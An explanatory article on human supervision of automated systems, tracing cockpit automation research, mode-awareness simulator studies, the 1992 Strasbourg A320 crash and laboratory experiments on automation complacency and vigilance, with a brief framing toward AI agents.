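# Human oversight of automated systems, from the cockpit research of the 1990s to AI agents

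## What it means to supervise an automated system

In human oversight of automation, a machine does a task and a person remains responsible for catching its errors. This is routine in airliners, power stations and chemical plants, and more recently in software work, where people oversee AI agents. Agents are AI models that carry out a task in many steps, using tools to do things like run commands or operate a browser. Psychologists and engineers had already studied human oversight for decades, often in the cockpit, before it became routine in software work.

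Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define supervisory control as the human work of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. Instead of doing the task by hand, the supervisor sets goals for the machine, plans what it should do, enters that plan, monitors the result, works out what has gone wrong when there is a problem, and steps in. Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983), in *Supervisory Control Systems*, include ships, urban transit, deep-sea robots and the monitoring of hospital patients among their examples. They add that the operator's decisions can have very serious consequences, and that good decisions depend on taking in a lot of information quickly.

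### Before, during or after the action

A person can supervise a machine by approving each action before the machine takes it, by watching it work with the power to intervene, or by reviewing the work once it is finished. These methods differ in what happens when the person does nothing. The machine waits if it needs approval, but goes ahead if the person is only watching. A review takes place after the machine has acted, so it helps only if someone can still undo an error or keep it from spreading. Approval and watching put a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action, or can stop it, before it takes effect.

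In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA report on cockpit design, Billings (1991) shows how finely a designer can grade these choices, using the example of an electronic checklist, which lists the steps a crew must carry out for a given fault. In one version, the computer identifies the problem and carries out the steps only after the crew consents. In a more automatic version, it identifies the problem and carries out the steps without any action from the crew. In a still more automatic version, it tells the crew only after it has carried out the steps, and in the most automatic version it doesn't tell them at all. After certain equipment failures, the McDonnell Douglas MD-11, an airliner that entered service around 1990, already rearranged its own systems and then told the pilots the result.

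Approval looks like the safest of these because the machine does not act until the person agrees. It takes some of the person's attention at every action, and it protects only as far as the person thinks before agreeing. Air traffic controllers were about to start sending instructions to aircraft by data link, and the computer would fly an instruction once the pilot accepted it. Billings was already asking whether pilots would fully consider what they accepted.

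### The glass cockpit

Most of the early evidence comes from the introduction of the glass cockpit. *Communications and Decision Making In The Glass Cockpit* (Lee, 1989) explains that this is a flight deck with computer screens in place of most of the electromechanical dials. The Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310 brought it into airline service in the 1980s. The computers behind the screens changed the pilot's job more than the screens did, and three devices did most of the flying.

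The autopilot moves the control surfaces. In its simplest form it only keeps the aircraft steady in pitch, roll and yaw. Later versions hold a heading or an altitude that the pilot selects, or follow a radio beam down to the runway. The autothrottle sets engine power, for instance to hold a chosen speed, and by 1991 nearly every jet airliner had one that could set the power even for takeoff. The flight management system directs both. Pilots type a route into it using a keypad and a small screen. It holds a database of airports, airways and radio beacons (32,500 navigation points in the MD-11's version) and a model of the aircraft's drag and engines. It uses these to work out where the aircraft is, predict the path ahead, and generate the steering and thrust commands to follow the route.

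Billings depicts the control of an aircraft as nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft steady from second to second, an intermediate one holds headings and altitudes, and the outermost one manages the whole trip. Each automated device takes over a loop and leaves the pilot with slower, less frequent decisions, but it also adds displays and another machine whose condition the pilot has to know. Crews had always kept track of position, fuel, weather and other traffic. Now they also had to follow the state of the autopilot and the flight management system, and pilots sometimes lost track of what those systems were doing. Lee describes the pilot's role as changing from controller to systems manager, whose main task is to watch the displays for deviations, which are very rare because the computers are reliable.

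Billings reports that automation may reduce pilots' workload in cruise, when there is little to do anyway, and add to it during climbs and descents near airports, when crews are busiest. This is because route changes come mostly at departure and arrival, and each one requires typing while looking at a small screen instead of outside. A fair number of pilots preferred not to use the flight management system below 10,000 feet during descent, although they then lost its stored altitude restrictions. Billings left open whether this pattern is inherent in automation or the result of clumsy interfaces.

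Highly automated two-pilot airliners had been in service for ten years by then, and accident rates in US air transport had stayed level or fallen. But the worry was about a small class of accidents that arose from the interaction between the crew and the automation.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why the job automation leaves to people may be harder than the job they did before. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants such as chemical works, with some examples from aircraft.

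The argument begins with the designer, who may regard human operators as unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, and often nobody has given much thought to helping the operator do them. In practice, the operator monitors the automatic system and takes over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with few actions, and the output settles smoothly, while a novice sends it swinging back and forth around the target. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may handle the plant like a novice. When operators have to take over, something is probably already wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

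Understanding fades in a similar way. An operator needs a good understanding of how the process behaves to work out a response to an unfamiliar fault, and people develop that understanding by using it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later generations would not have. The operator also needs to know what the process is doing now and where it is heading. Manual operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who must take over quickly from the automatic system has not had that time and has to act on minimal information.

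Bainbridge argued that operators can't be relied on just to watch a system and call an expert when something looks wrong. She cited laboratory studies of vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare signals, which found that even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for only about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the watching, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Lee describes a Boeing 747 that slowly lost cabin pressure over 40 minutes without anyone in the crew noticing, although the instruments showed the problem accurately the whole time.

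Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor has "an impossible task" when the computer was installed because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, as is often the case. The monitor cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see why it should be good enough to accept or reject them.

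This last step seems too strong as a general claim, because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. A pilot who could never calculate the most economical route can still see on a map that a route leads to the wrong place. Billings describes this kind of check in the newer cockpits, where the screen drew a changed flight plan before the pilots activated it. They could see whether the plan was reasonable, but not necessarily whether it was the one air traffic control had asked for. The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion, that a supervisor can often judge whether the machine's output is plausible but may miss a plausible error.

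Most of the remedies in Bainbridge give up some of the savings that automation was meant to bring. A system can shut itself down where stopping does little harm, but an aircraft cannot stop in flight. Operators can run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on a simulator, although no simulator can prepare them for a fault that nobody has thought of. The computer can work by methods and at a pace that a person can follow, even when other ways would be more efficient. The paper's last irony is that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person, may require the greatest spending on training.

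Bainbridge's paper reports no experiment of its own, and some of its claims are better supported than others. The limit on vigilance is based on a body of laboratory work, but Bainbridge's fear about later generations of operators was still a forecast in 1983.

### What the crews of the Boeing 757 thought

In the United States, NASA's Ames Research Center had taken up the question in 1979, when committees of Congress were naming automation as a safety problem for the decade ahead. *Transition to Glass* (Wiener, Chute and Moses, 1999) describes how this led to several field studies of airline crews as they moved to the new aircraft. The best known is *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (1989), by Earl Wiener of the University of Miami. He studied Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines over three years and asked them how the aircraft compared with the ones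 they had flown before.

The study included a questionnaire in which pilots rated 36 statements on a scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement. By the second phase, the median pilot had 1,100 hours on the 757, which was the first automated aircraft for most of the pilots.

Wiener's 1990 conference paper, *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, reported that pilots were enthusiastic about the new equipment, which was highly reliable and worked as its makers had advertised. The same pilots had reservations about safety, and many worried that complacency would affect their own performance. They split almost evenly over the statement that automation does not reduce total workload, so an average would have hidden the disagreement. Wiener suggested that both groups could be right because the new cockpit required less physical work but more planning, choosing and monitoring, so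 total workload could rise or fall.

Opinion on errors was also mixed. Wiener thought that automation made new and more serious kinds of error possible, but a later simulator experiment gave that idea little support. Wiener and colleagues describe how crews flew the same scenario in either the older DC-9 or the MD-88, its glass-cockpit descendant. The MD-88 crews felt somewhat busier, but their errors were no more severe. This was a single comparison between two related aircraft, and it could easily have missed very rare blunders.

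These attitudes proved durable. In 1998, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward, in *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, put 15 of Wiener's statements and one of their own to Boeing 757 and 767 pilots at a different airline. They received 562 usable replies to 2,909 questionnaires. These pilots had more than twice as many hours on the type as Wiener's and were slightly more positive about automation. Those with more experience of automated flying were more comfortable with it. The average answer on whether crews make fewer errors in automated aircraft was almost exactly neutral, at 3.02 on a scale from 1 to 5.

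Surveys like these are good evidence of how the job feels but much weaker evidence of how well people do it, because pilots cannot report errors they did not notice.

### Counting what a reviewer catches

Measuring how well a person checks an automated system requires three quantities. Suppose a system takes 1,000 actions and 10 of them are wrong. The base rate, the share of all reviewed actions that are wrong, is 1%. A reviewer looks at every action and stops 8 of the 10 wrong ones, so the detection rate, the share of errors caught, is 80%. The reviewer also stops 99 of the 990 harmless actions, which is a false alarm rate of 10%. Of the 107 actions the reviewer stopped, about one in 13 was wrong.

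If the machine improves until only one action in 1,000 is wrong, and the reviewer is exactly as good as before, the reviewer will still raise about 100 false alarms per 1,000 actions and catch at most one real error. The reviewer therefore has good reason to raise fewer alarms. Someone who approves everything without looking will be right 999 times out of 1,000 but will catch no errors.

A supervisor's good record of correct verdicts is almost no evidence that the supervisor is checking the system's work. To measure how often supervisors catch errors, researchers have to know beforehand where the errors are, so they deliberately put faults into simulators.

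## Pilots who lost track of what the autopilot was doing

In Wiener's study, more than half of the Boeing 757 pilots with over a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still did things that surprised them. The ratings could not show what those surprises were. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) asked pilots to describe such surprises. They sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. About two thirds of these said that the automation still surprised them, and 45% said that it had modes or features they did not understand.

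A mode is a setting that determines how the automation responds to a given input. The 737-300 gave its pilots at least five ways to change altitude, using different modes, and the system could switch between some modes without a command from the pilot. Twenty-eight of the reports concerned changes of this kind. In the most common one, the pilot has told the autopilot to hold a certain rate of climb or descent. If the aircraft can't keep a safe airspeed at that rate, the system switches to a mode that protects the speed, and the rate can change dramatically without any action by the pilot.

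Other surprises came when the automation failed to act. One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000, and they did not enter the new cruising altitude in the flight management system. When they reached the point where the display showed the descent starting, the aircraft stayed level. By the time the pilots had worked out why, their speed had dropped from 280 knots to 190. They then started the descent themselves, and the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

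These pilots had lost mode awareness, Sarter and Woods's term for knowing what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next.

### An hour in the simulator

Sarter and Woods designed a simulated flight with built-in difficulties to find problems that a survey would miss, and published a journal version of the experiment in 1994. Twenty airline pilots each flew a 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 simulator. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service, for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training on it. An instructor played both the second pilot and air traffic control. An observer sat behind them, introduced the failures, and recorded what the pilot did on a prepared sheet of possible actions. During quiet stretches, the researchers asked what the pilot expected the system to do next, or what would happen if part of it failed.

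Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, building a holding pattern or setting up an instrument landing. On seven other tasks, more than 14 pilots had trouble. Two of these were predicting which mode labels would appear on the display during takeoff and knowing when the system becomes ready to abandon a landing. Two more concerned how the computer manages speed in an automatic descent and where it ends the descent. The other three were an aborted takeoff, an order to break off an approach, and the loss of a radio signal.

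The aborted takeoff is the clearest example. At the start of a takeoff, the pilot moves the thrust levers partway forward and presses a button, and the autothrottle moves them the rest of the way to takeoff power. It keeps driving them until the aircraft reaches 64 knots, after which they stay in place unless the pilot moves them. A pilot who aborts the takeoff at 40 knots has to disconnect the autothrottle as well as pull the levers back, or it will push them forward again.

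Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how to abort the takeoff at 40 knots. Sixteen of the 20 said they would pull back the levers, reverse the engines and brake, but did not mention the autothrottle. When the researchers asked about it directly, three of the 16 realised what they had missed. Two others were unsure and said they would hold the levers back by hand, just in case. Four pilots gave the right answer at once, although one thought the autothrottle step was just standard procedure and did not know its purpose.

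The pilots were answering a question rather than stopping an aircraft, and a pilot who felt the levers push forward might well hold them back, as some of them argued afterwards. Sarter and Woods doubted this, because a pilot who does not know that the levers will move is unlikely to be ready for it. A second pilot would also help less than one might hope. If the 20 had been paired at random, both pilots would have left out the step in about 63% of the crews.

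The order to break off an approach tested whether pilots knew how to leave the automatic approach mode, in which the autopilot follows radio beams down to the runway. Once the autopilot has locked on to the beams, the usual buttons for choosing a heading or holding an altitude have no effect, even if air traffic control orders an immediate turn to avoid a collision. The pilot has to press the go-around buttons on the thrust levers, retune a radio, or switch off both the autopilot and the steering guidance on the displays. Three pilots knew all three methods and seven knew none. Six thought that pressing the approach button a second time would work. In a real case from the survey, a crew told to turn urgently tried two buttons without success, then switched off all the automatic flight systems.

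The lost signal was the glideslope, the radio beam that marks the correct angle of descent to the runway. The observer cut it off at about 3,000 feet. The pointer for the beam and the steering bars disappeared from the main display, and the aircraft kept descending at the rate it had at that moment. A warning flag appeared only on a standby instrument. The disappearing symbols were evidently a poor alarm, since some pilots took several minutes to notice although they were looking directly at the display. An aircraft that descends from 3,000 feet at 800 feet a minute reaches the ground in less than four minutes. The researchers did not time the pilots precisely.

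The experienced pilots did much better than the trainees on only three tasks. They were also less likely to enter a new target, such as an altitude, and then forget to switch on the mode that would take the aircraft there. Five of the six trainees did this at least once, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots who forgot were treating the computer like a colleague, who would understand a new target as an instruction to head for it.

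The experienced pilots had more trouble than expected from their answers to earlier surveys. "I never knew that I did not know this," one participant said afterwards. If people are often unaware of such gaps in their knowledge, a supervisor's confidence is a poor guide to whether they understand the system.

### Why routine flying does not expose the gaps

Psychologists first studied mode errors in simple devices such as word processors. Someone who types a command in the wrong mode sees the wrong result and corrects it. In an airliner, the consequences of a wrong setting may appear much later. The mode can also change when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or approaches a speed limit, or as an indirect result of something the pilot does.

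Sarter and Woods trace part of the 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore to an indirect mode change. In the A320's open descent mode, the engines go to idle and the autopilot lowers the nose as far as needed to hold the selected speed, ignoring any altitude limits in the flight plan. A pilot can choose this mode by pulling a knob, but it also comes on when the pilot dials in a lower altitude while the aircraft is within 200 feet of the altitude selected earlier. On their account, the pilot at Bangalore dialled in a lower altitude without realising how close the aircraft was to the earlier one. A pilot who didn't expect the mode to change had little reason to check it. The crew discovered the mistake ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

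The displays did not make such changes easy to notice. Pilots read the active modes from short labels and had to combine these with target values shown elsewhere in the cockpit. Some older cues had also disappeared. In the A320, the thrust levers stay still when the autothrottle changes the power, so pilots can no longer see or feel the change through them.

Bainbridge's operators depended on learning by use, which works badly when the displays hide why something happened, because a pilot with a wrong idea about the automation sees little that would correct it. Pilots also relied on a few familiar modes and switched to simpler ones when a situation became complicated. Few ever have to abort a takeoff below 64 knots, so they can fly for years without learning that they would do it wrong. In *What's it doing now?*, a talk on research at Boeing, Mumaw (2000) added that training for the new cockpits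 covered only the basics and left pilots to learn the rest in service. They had no teacher there, and the automation was so complex that its behaviour could seem inconsistent.

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, define an automation surprise as a situation in which the automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. The risk is greatest when the system acts without an immediately preceding command, the pilot does not fully understand how it works, and the displays give weak feedback about what it is doing. Crews generally discovered the mismatch from the aircraft's movement, for instance when it flew through the altitude where it should have levelled off. At cruising height that usually leaves time to recover, but close to the ground it may not.

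### Newer aircraft and eye-tracking

The 737-300 belonged to the first generation of glass cockpits, so later designs might have removed the problem. The same two researchers then studied the A320, whose automation could do more by itself. They published surprises reported by A320 pilots in 1997 and a study of complete simulated flights in 2000. Mode errors and surprises still occurred. Pilots also had more opportunities to step in late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. The researchers thought this might be because the automation acted more independently and its parts were more closely connected.

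Researchers from NASA, the University of Illinois and Boeing wanted to know whether monitoring breaks down because pilots scan the displays badly or because they do not know what to expect. An observer in a simulator can see that a pilot missed something but not where the pilot was looking, so the researchers recorded the eye movements of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots, ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, during a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Mumaw writes that air traffic control took the aircraft off its programmed route, so the pilots had to get the automation back on to it. The researchers also artificially changed a mode label three times to see whether the pilots noticed, and removed the glideslope signal near the end of the flight. Afterward, the pilots took a test of how well they understood the automation.

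The results, published in 2007, suggest that the two problems are connected. The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than at the mode labels. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was on, or to notice when a mode changed automatically. At other times they looked at a label without working out what it meant for the aircraft's path. A pilot who doesn't expect a mode change has no particular reason to look for one, and seeing a mode's name is of little use without understanding what the mode does.

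Missing a label is not always a serious lapse. A pilot who watches speed and altitude will catch many problems, though late, once they have affected the flight, and an artificial change of label may not affect the flight at all. A later paper on the study's method, *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, points out that people can look straight at an indication without understanding it, and can know about something they have not looked at. Evidence that a supervisor looked in the right place therefore does not show whether they checked what was there.

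### Strasbourg, January 1992

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) reconstructs the flight almost second by second.

The approach had no glideslope beam, so the crew had to set the descent themselves. The captain had correctly calculated the published slope as 3.3 degrees. The A320's autopilot panel used the same window for two kinds of descent setting. In flight path angle mode, 3.3 produced a descent of 3.3 degrees, while in vertical speed mode, 33 produced a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. Sarter and Woods note that the two settings look almost the same in the window, though nobody would confuse them when saying them aloud. At the normal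 approach speed, the aircraft should have descended at about 800 feet a minute, but it descended at 3,300.

The descent lasted 58 seconds and began at the right distance from the airport. Radar guidance had put the aircraft to the left of the approach track, and both pilots concentrated on getting back to it while extending the flaps and lowering the landing gear. About 20 seconds into the descent, the vertical speed indicator reached the end of its scale, turned amber and stayed there. The captain noticed that the aircraft was flying too fast and extended the airbrakes, which slowed it but didn't deal with the cause. Soon afterwards the aircraft reached a point where the procedure called for a height check. Neither pilot made the check, and the aircraft was about 550 feet below the minimum height for that point. The captain said quietly that they would have to watch that it didn't descend,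 but nobody intervened. The autopilot was still flying the aircraft a second before the impact.

The investigators could not establish with certainty why it descended so fast. Fire had badly damaged the main flight recorder. A second recorder preserved much of the same data, but neither recorded what the pilots had dialled in or what the panel displayed. From simulations and the surviving data, the investigators concluded that the autopilot was almost certainly in vertical speed mode, and they kept three explanations for the setting:

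- The pilots believed that the autopilot was in flight path angle mode, because they had forgotten to change the mode or had pressed the wrong button.
- They meant to use vertical speed mode but dialled in 33 mechanically, because it was the figure from the briefing.
- The panel malfunctioned, either in the button that changes the mode or in the value it passed to the autopilot.

The investigators considered each of the first two explanations quite probable and a malfunction very improbable. They could not exclude a malfunction because, eight months after the accident, a panel on another A320 passed on values its pilots had not selected. It was the only such fault known in 1.4 million flying hours.

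Sarter and Woods cite Strasbourg, along with Bangalore, as an example of what too many modes can lead to. The official findings support this only in part, because the pilot may have known the mode and dialled in the wrong number. Under all three explanations, the crew failed to notice that the aircraft was descending four times too fast. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism attributes this to factors including poor cross-checking between the pilots, a sudden rise in workload, and a display that was adequate in normal flight but did not do enough to alert a crew who had made an error.

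Neither pilot knew the A320 well, as the captain had 162 hours on it and the co-pilot 61. The investigators cited an estimate that pilots need about 800 hours on an aircraft of this generation to form a clear idea of what they do and don't know about it. That estimate may be too low, because the experienced pilots in the 737-300 experiment averaged about 1,000 hours and many still had gaps in their knowledge.

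The investigators found at least two earlier incidents, in different countries, that looked very much like confusion between the two modes. Neither the manufacturer nor the certification authorities had known about them. One airline had already forbidden its crews to use flight path angle mode, because it did not want to pay for the extra training it thought the mode required.

The aircraft also lacked a ground proximity warning system, which would have been the crew's last chance of a warning. The system sounds an alarm when the ground is dangerously close. French rules did not require one, and according to Flight International, Air Inter had chosen not to install it because it produced many false alarms.

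### Pilot error or a failure of coordination

The crash led to a criminal prosecution. Flight International reports that the court acquitted Airbus's former chief engineer of charges over the aircraft's design, and that the autopilot controls have since changed. People in the industry also argued about whether pilots or machines were at fault in such accidents.

Woods and Sarter, who had taken part in the US regulator's 1996 review of modern cockpits, collected designers' replies to evidence of these problems. Some designers answered that the system had performed as designed, or that the crew had behaved erratically. Others thought that certain pilots or airlines had trouble with modern technology. Critics blamed the amount of automation. Woods and Sarter locate the fault in the coordination between crew and machine, and they reject both positions for assuming that either the human or the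 machine must have failed by itself. The computer can follow its settings correctly while the crew act sensibly on what they believe those settings to be, and the accident happens because nothing reveals the difference soon enough.

The simulator results are the best support for this view, because individual carelessness is unlikely to explain why 16 of 20 qualified pilots left out the same step. But the experiment did not compare different displays or training courses, so it can't show how much improving either one would have helped.

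In the designers' defence, many crews flew these aircraft safely, and the pilots at Strasbourg omitted many of the spoken checks their airline required. Woods and Sarter accept that such accidents are rare, which they attribute to the skill with which pilots and airlines work around awkward automation, using cautionary notes, simple recipes and rules against using certain features. This is plausible, but it makes their theory hard to refute from accident records alone, because they can credit safe flights to the crews and blame accidents on the design.

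The two diagnoses lead to different remedies. If the pilot is the problem, the obvious remedy is more discipline or a stricter procedure. If the problem is coordination, designers should also reduce the number of modes and show what the automation is about to do, and airlines should keep giving experienced pilots practice in rare situations. Woods and Sarter found that economic pressure discouraged this practice. When training improved, airlines tended to shorten it and keep the same standard.

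Sarter and Woods also considered requiring every person and machine involved to accept each input before it took effect. This would help the crew keep track of the settings, but it would add work that automation was supposed to reduce. Another option was a computer that blocked or queried doubtful commands. To do this well, it would have to determine what the pilot intended and whether the command made sense in the circumstances. Otherwise it would have to query almost every action and would risk interrupting pilots when they were busiest.

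## Operators who missed the failures of a reliable machine

The automation surprised many of the pilots in the simulators because they did not know how it worked. But people also miss the failures of automation they understand, such as a program that monitors four gauges and corrects any that drift. Before psychologists measured this, NASA's scheme for sorting pilots' incident reports already had a category for it called complacency, which Billings and others defined in 1976 as self-satisfaction that can make people less vigilant because they wrongly assume all is well.

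This definition describes a state of mind, which is hard to establish from an incident report, so researchers looked at behaviour they could observe. Defined by behaviour, automation complacency means checking an automated system less than is warranted and so missing its failures. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) treat these monitoring failures as one result of relying too much on automation. They name workload and the automation's reliability and consistency among the factors that affect how well people monitor.

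### Four gauges, a joystick and two fuel tanks

Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist at the Catholic University of America in Washington, tried to produce complacency in the laboratory. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people, who worked on a simple PC flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described the first experiment, which had 24 adult participants.

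Each person did three tasks at once, each in its own window on the screen. In the tracking task, they used a joystick to keep a drifting circle in the centre of the window. In the fuel task, they switched pumps on and off to hold two main tanks at a set level. In the third, they watched four gauges showing temperature and pressure. The pointers normally wavered around the middle of the scale, but occasionally one began to waver around a different point, which counted as a malfunction.

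A computer program did most of this third job. When it detected a fault, a red light came on and the program corrected the fault in four seconds. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key before the fault disappeared.

Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes, at unpredictable moments. In one group, the program's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) for half the participants and nine (56.25%) for the other half. In a second group, its reliability switched between these two levels every ten minutes. In both groups, the program therefore left an average of four and a half malfunctions for participants to catch every ten minutes. Everyone was told to concentrate on tracking and fuel because the gauges were automated, but also that the program was not completely reliable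 and that they had to deal with any malfunction it missed.

The researchers expected constant reliability to do more harm than varying reliability. They based this on the work of the psychologist Ellen Langer, who had proposed that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and keep that view if the device goes on behaving the same way. A program whose reliability kept changing would give them less chance to form a fixed view.

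The two groups did not differ reliably in the first ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant program were doing much worse, and the gap lasted for the rest of the experiment. Overall, they caught about 33% of the program's failures, while the people with the alternating program caught about 82%. The program caught about 72% of malfunctions on average, so a supervisor from the constant-program group raised the total to roughly 81%, and one from the alternating-program group raised it to roughly 95%.

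Parasuraman and colleagues checked several other explanations. The two groups had been equally good at monitoring the gauges when they did the whole job by hand, so skill did not explain the difference. They responded equally fast, so neither group was trading speed for accuracy. They also did equally well at tracking and fuel management, so the second group had not detected more failures by neglecting the other tasks.

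Within the constant group, people whose program missed seven malfunctions in 16 did no better at catching them than people whose program missed two. This doesn't fit the idea that people relaxed because the machine was so good. A possible reason is that when the program failed, the light stayed green and the pointer soon went back to normal, so someone who seldom looked at the gauges would seldom see evidence against the program. The experiment was small, though, and could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two halves of the group.

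For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the program off to simulate a complete breakdown. The people who had worked with the constant program then monitored the gauges better than before, but still not as well as the others.

### The same job with nothing else to do

In the second experiment, people only had to watch the gauges. They caught the failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the program's reliability was constant or alternating.

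This rules out the simplest explanation of the first experiment, that the failures were too hard to see. People could see a shifted pointer when they had time to look at it. The result also shows that a machine's steady performance alone doesn't make people stop checking it. Someone with no other task loses nothing by looking at the gauges, whatever they think of the program. When they also have to handle tracking and fuel, looking at the gauges takes time from tasks that will visibly go wrong if neglected, and the gauges are the only job that seems to be taken care of.

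Another experiment in the 1992 report supports this by taking a task away. Parasuraman and colleagues had people watch the gauges by hand while the computer took over either the tracking or the fuel task for ten minutes. People responded to the gauges faster and, less clearly, more accurately, but the benefit faded with practice. The same experiment gave a rough measure of how closely people watched a task that the computer was doing. The researchers built small deviations into the automated task and asked people to report them afterwards. People reported half of the deviations in tracking, 40% of those on the gauges and a quarter of those in the fuel task. They may have noticed more than they reported, because they had to remember the deviations until the end of a block.

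These participants were not pilots, and no airline would accept a system that missed one fault in eight. Parasuraman and colleagues thought complacency could still limit operators' performance after a total failure if the system were between 99% and 100% reliable. Their data could not show this, because even their more reliable program failed twice every ten minutes.

### Long watches and rare targets

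Bainbridge's case against relying on human monitors rested on vigilance research. That research began during the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why radar operators missed targets late in their watches. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in equal steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps as time went on.

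Grier and colleagues (2003) argue that this sort of watching, which psychologists long regarded as tedious but easy, is demanding mental work. They argue that people get worse at it because the effort is hard to keep up. Sharpe and Tyndall go further in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* and call perfect vigilance fundamentally impossible. If they are right, telling a supervisor to concentrate harder will not help much.

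The vigilance decline differs from complacency, although in both cases people miss more after a while. The decline occurs even without automation or a second task, as it did when Mackworth's observers had only the pointer to watch. The losses in the 1993 experiment disappeared when watching was the only task, so tiredness from watching can't be their main cause. The experiment doesn't show that a person with no other task can monitor reliably for hours, since the 1993 sessions lasted only half an hour and a pointer that stays shifted for ten seconds is easier to spot than the brief or faint signals in most vigilance tests.

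Failures are also hard to catch because they are rare. Grier and colleagues note that only 2% to 5% of the events in a typical laboratory vigilance task are signals, and that the share may be lower in real work. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools among other objects in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in 100 did.

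When targets are rare, people tend to need more evidence before they call something a target, and they give up a search sooner. These habits save time and reduce false alarms, but they also make people miss more targets. The baggage screener has at least looked at the bag, whereas a complacent operator may not have looked at the gauge at all. This difference affects the remedy, because making the screener look at more bags does not lower a threshold that is too high.

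In the first complacency experiment, the rarity of failures seems to have mattered little, since people with two failures to find every ten minutes did about as well as people with seven. But an airline crew may go months without a failure of a given kind. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure*, came closer to this by having the program fail only once, either early or late in a 30-minute session. People who also had to do the tracking and fuel tasks were worse at catching the failure than people who only watched the gauges, and fewer of them caught it late in the session than early. Because each participant had only one failure to catch, the experiment provides little evidence of how often any one person would miss a failure.

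### How often an operator should look

In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the way researchers had inferred complacency from missed failures. An operator with several things to watch has to divide their attention among them, and the best division depends on how quickly each one changes, how often it fails and how much harm a missed failure would do. Even an operator who divides their attention in the best way will miss some failures, so a missed failure does not prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher has to work out how often the operator should have looked and then show that the operator looked less often.

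Suppose a fault shows on a gauge for 10 seconds and then vanishes, and an operator checks the gauge once every 30 seconds. If the fault can start at any moment, the operator will catch it one time in three. An operator who deeply distrusts the machine but has time for only one look every 30 seconds will miss as many faults as one who trusts it completely and checks just as often. More generally, if a fault stays visible for *w* seconds and the operator checks every *T* seconds, where *T* is at least *w*, the chance of catching it is *w*/*T*.

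The faults in the 1993 experiment also lasted ten seconds, and the people with the constant program caught about a third of them. Someone who glanced at the gauges every half minute would catch about the same share.

Whether that was too seldom depends on how the benefit of a look compares with the harm of turning away from the other tasks. With the better program, there were two failures in 600 seconds, each visible for ten seconds, so a look at a random moment had a 1 in 30 chance of finding one. Such a look was worthwhile only if missing a failure was more than 30 times as bad as briefly turning away from the other tasks. With the worse program, the chance of finding a failure was about 1 in 9. The participants knew only that they should concentrate on tracking and fuel and still catch whatever the program missed, which doesn't determine how often they should have looked.

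In this example, if every look disrupts the operator's other tasks equally, the operator should check every ten seconds and catch every failure if a look is worth the disruption, and otherwise not check at all. In practice, each look becomes more disruptive as checks become more frequent, so an intermediate rate can be best. An operator who checks at that rate will therefore miss some failures.

The objection is partly about blame. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article by an aviation safety consultancy, quotes Moray and Inagaki's complaint that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the design may be responsible. The example supports their point. If the display kept each fault visible for 30 seconds, the same operator would catch every one without looking more often.

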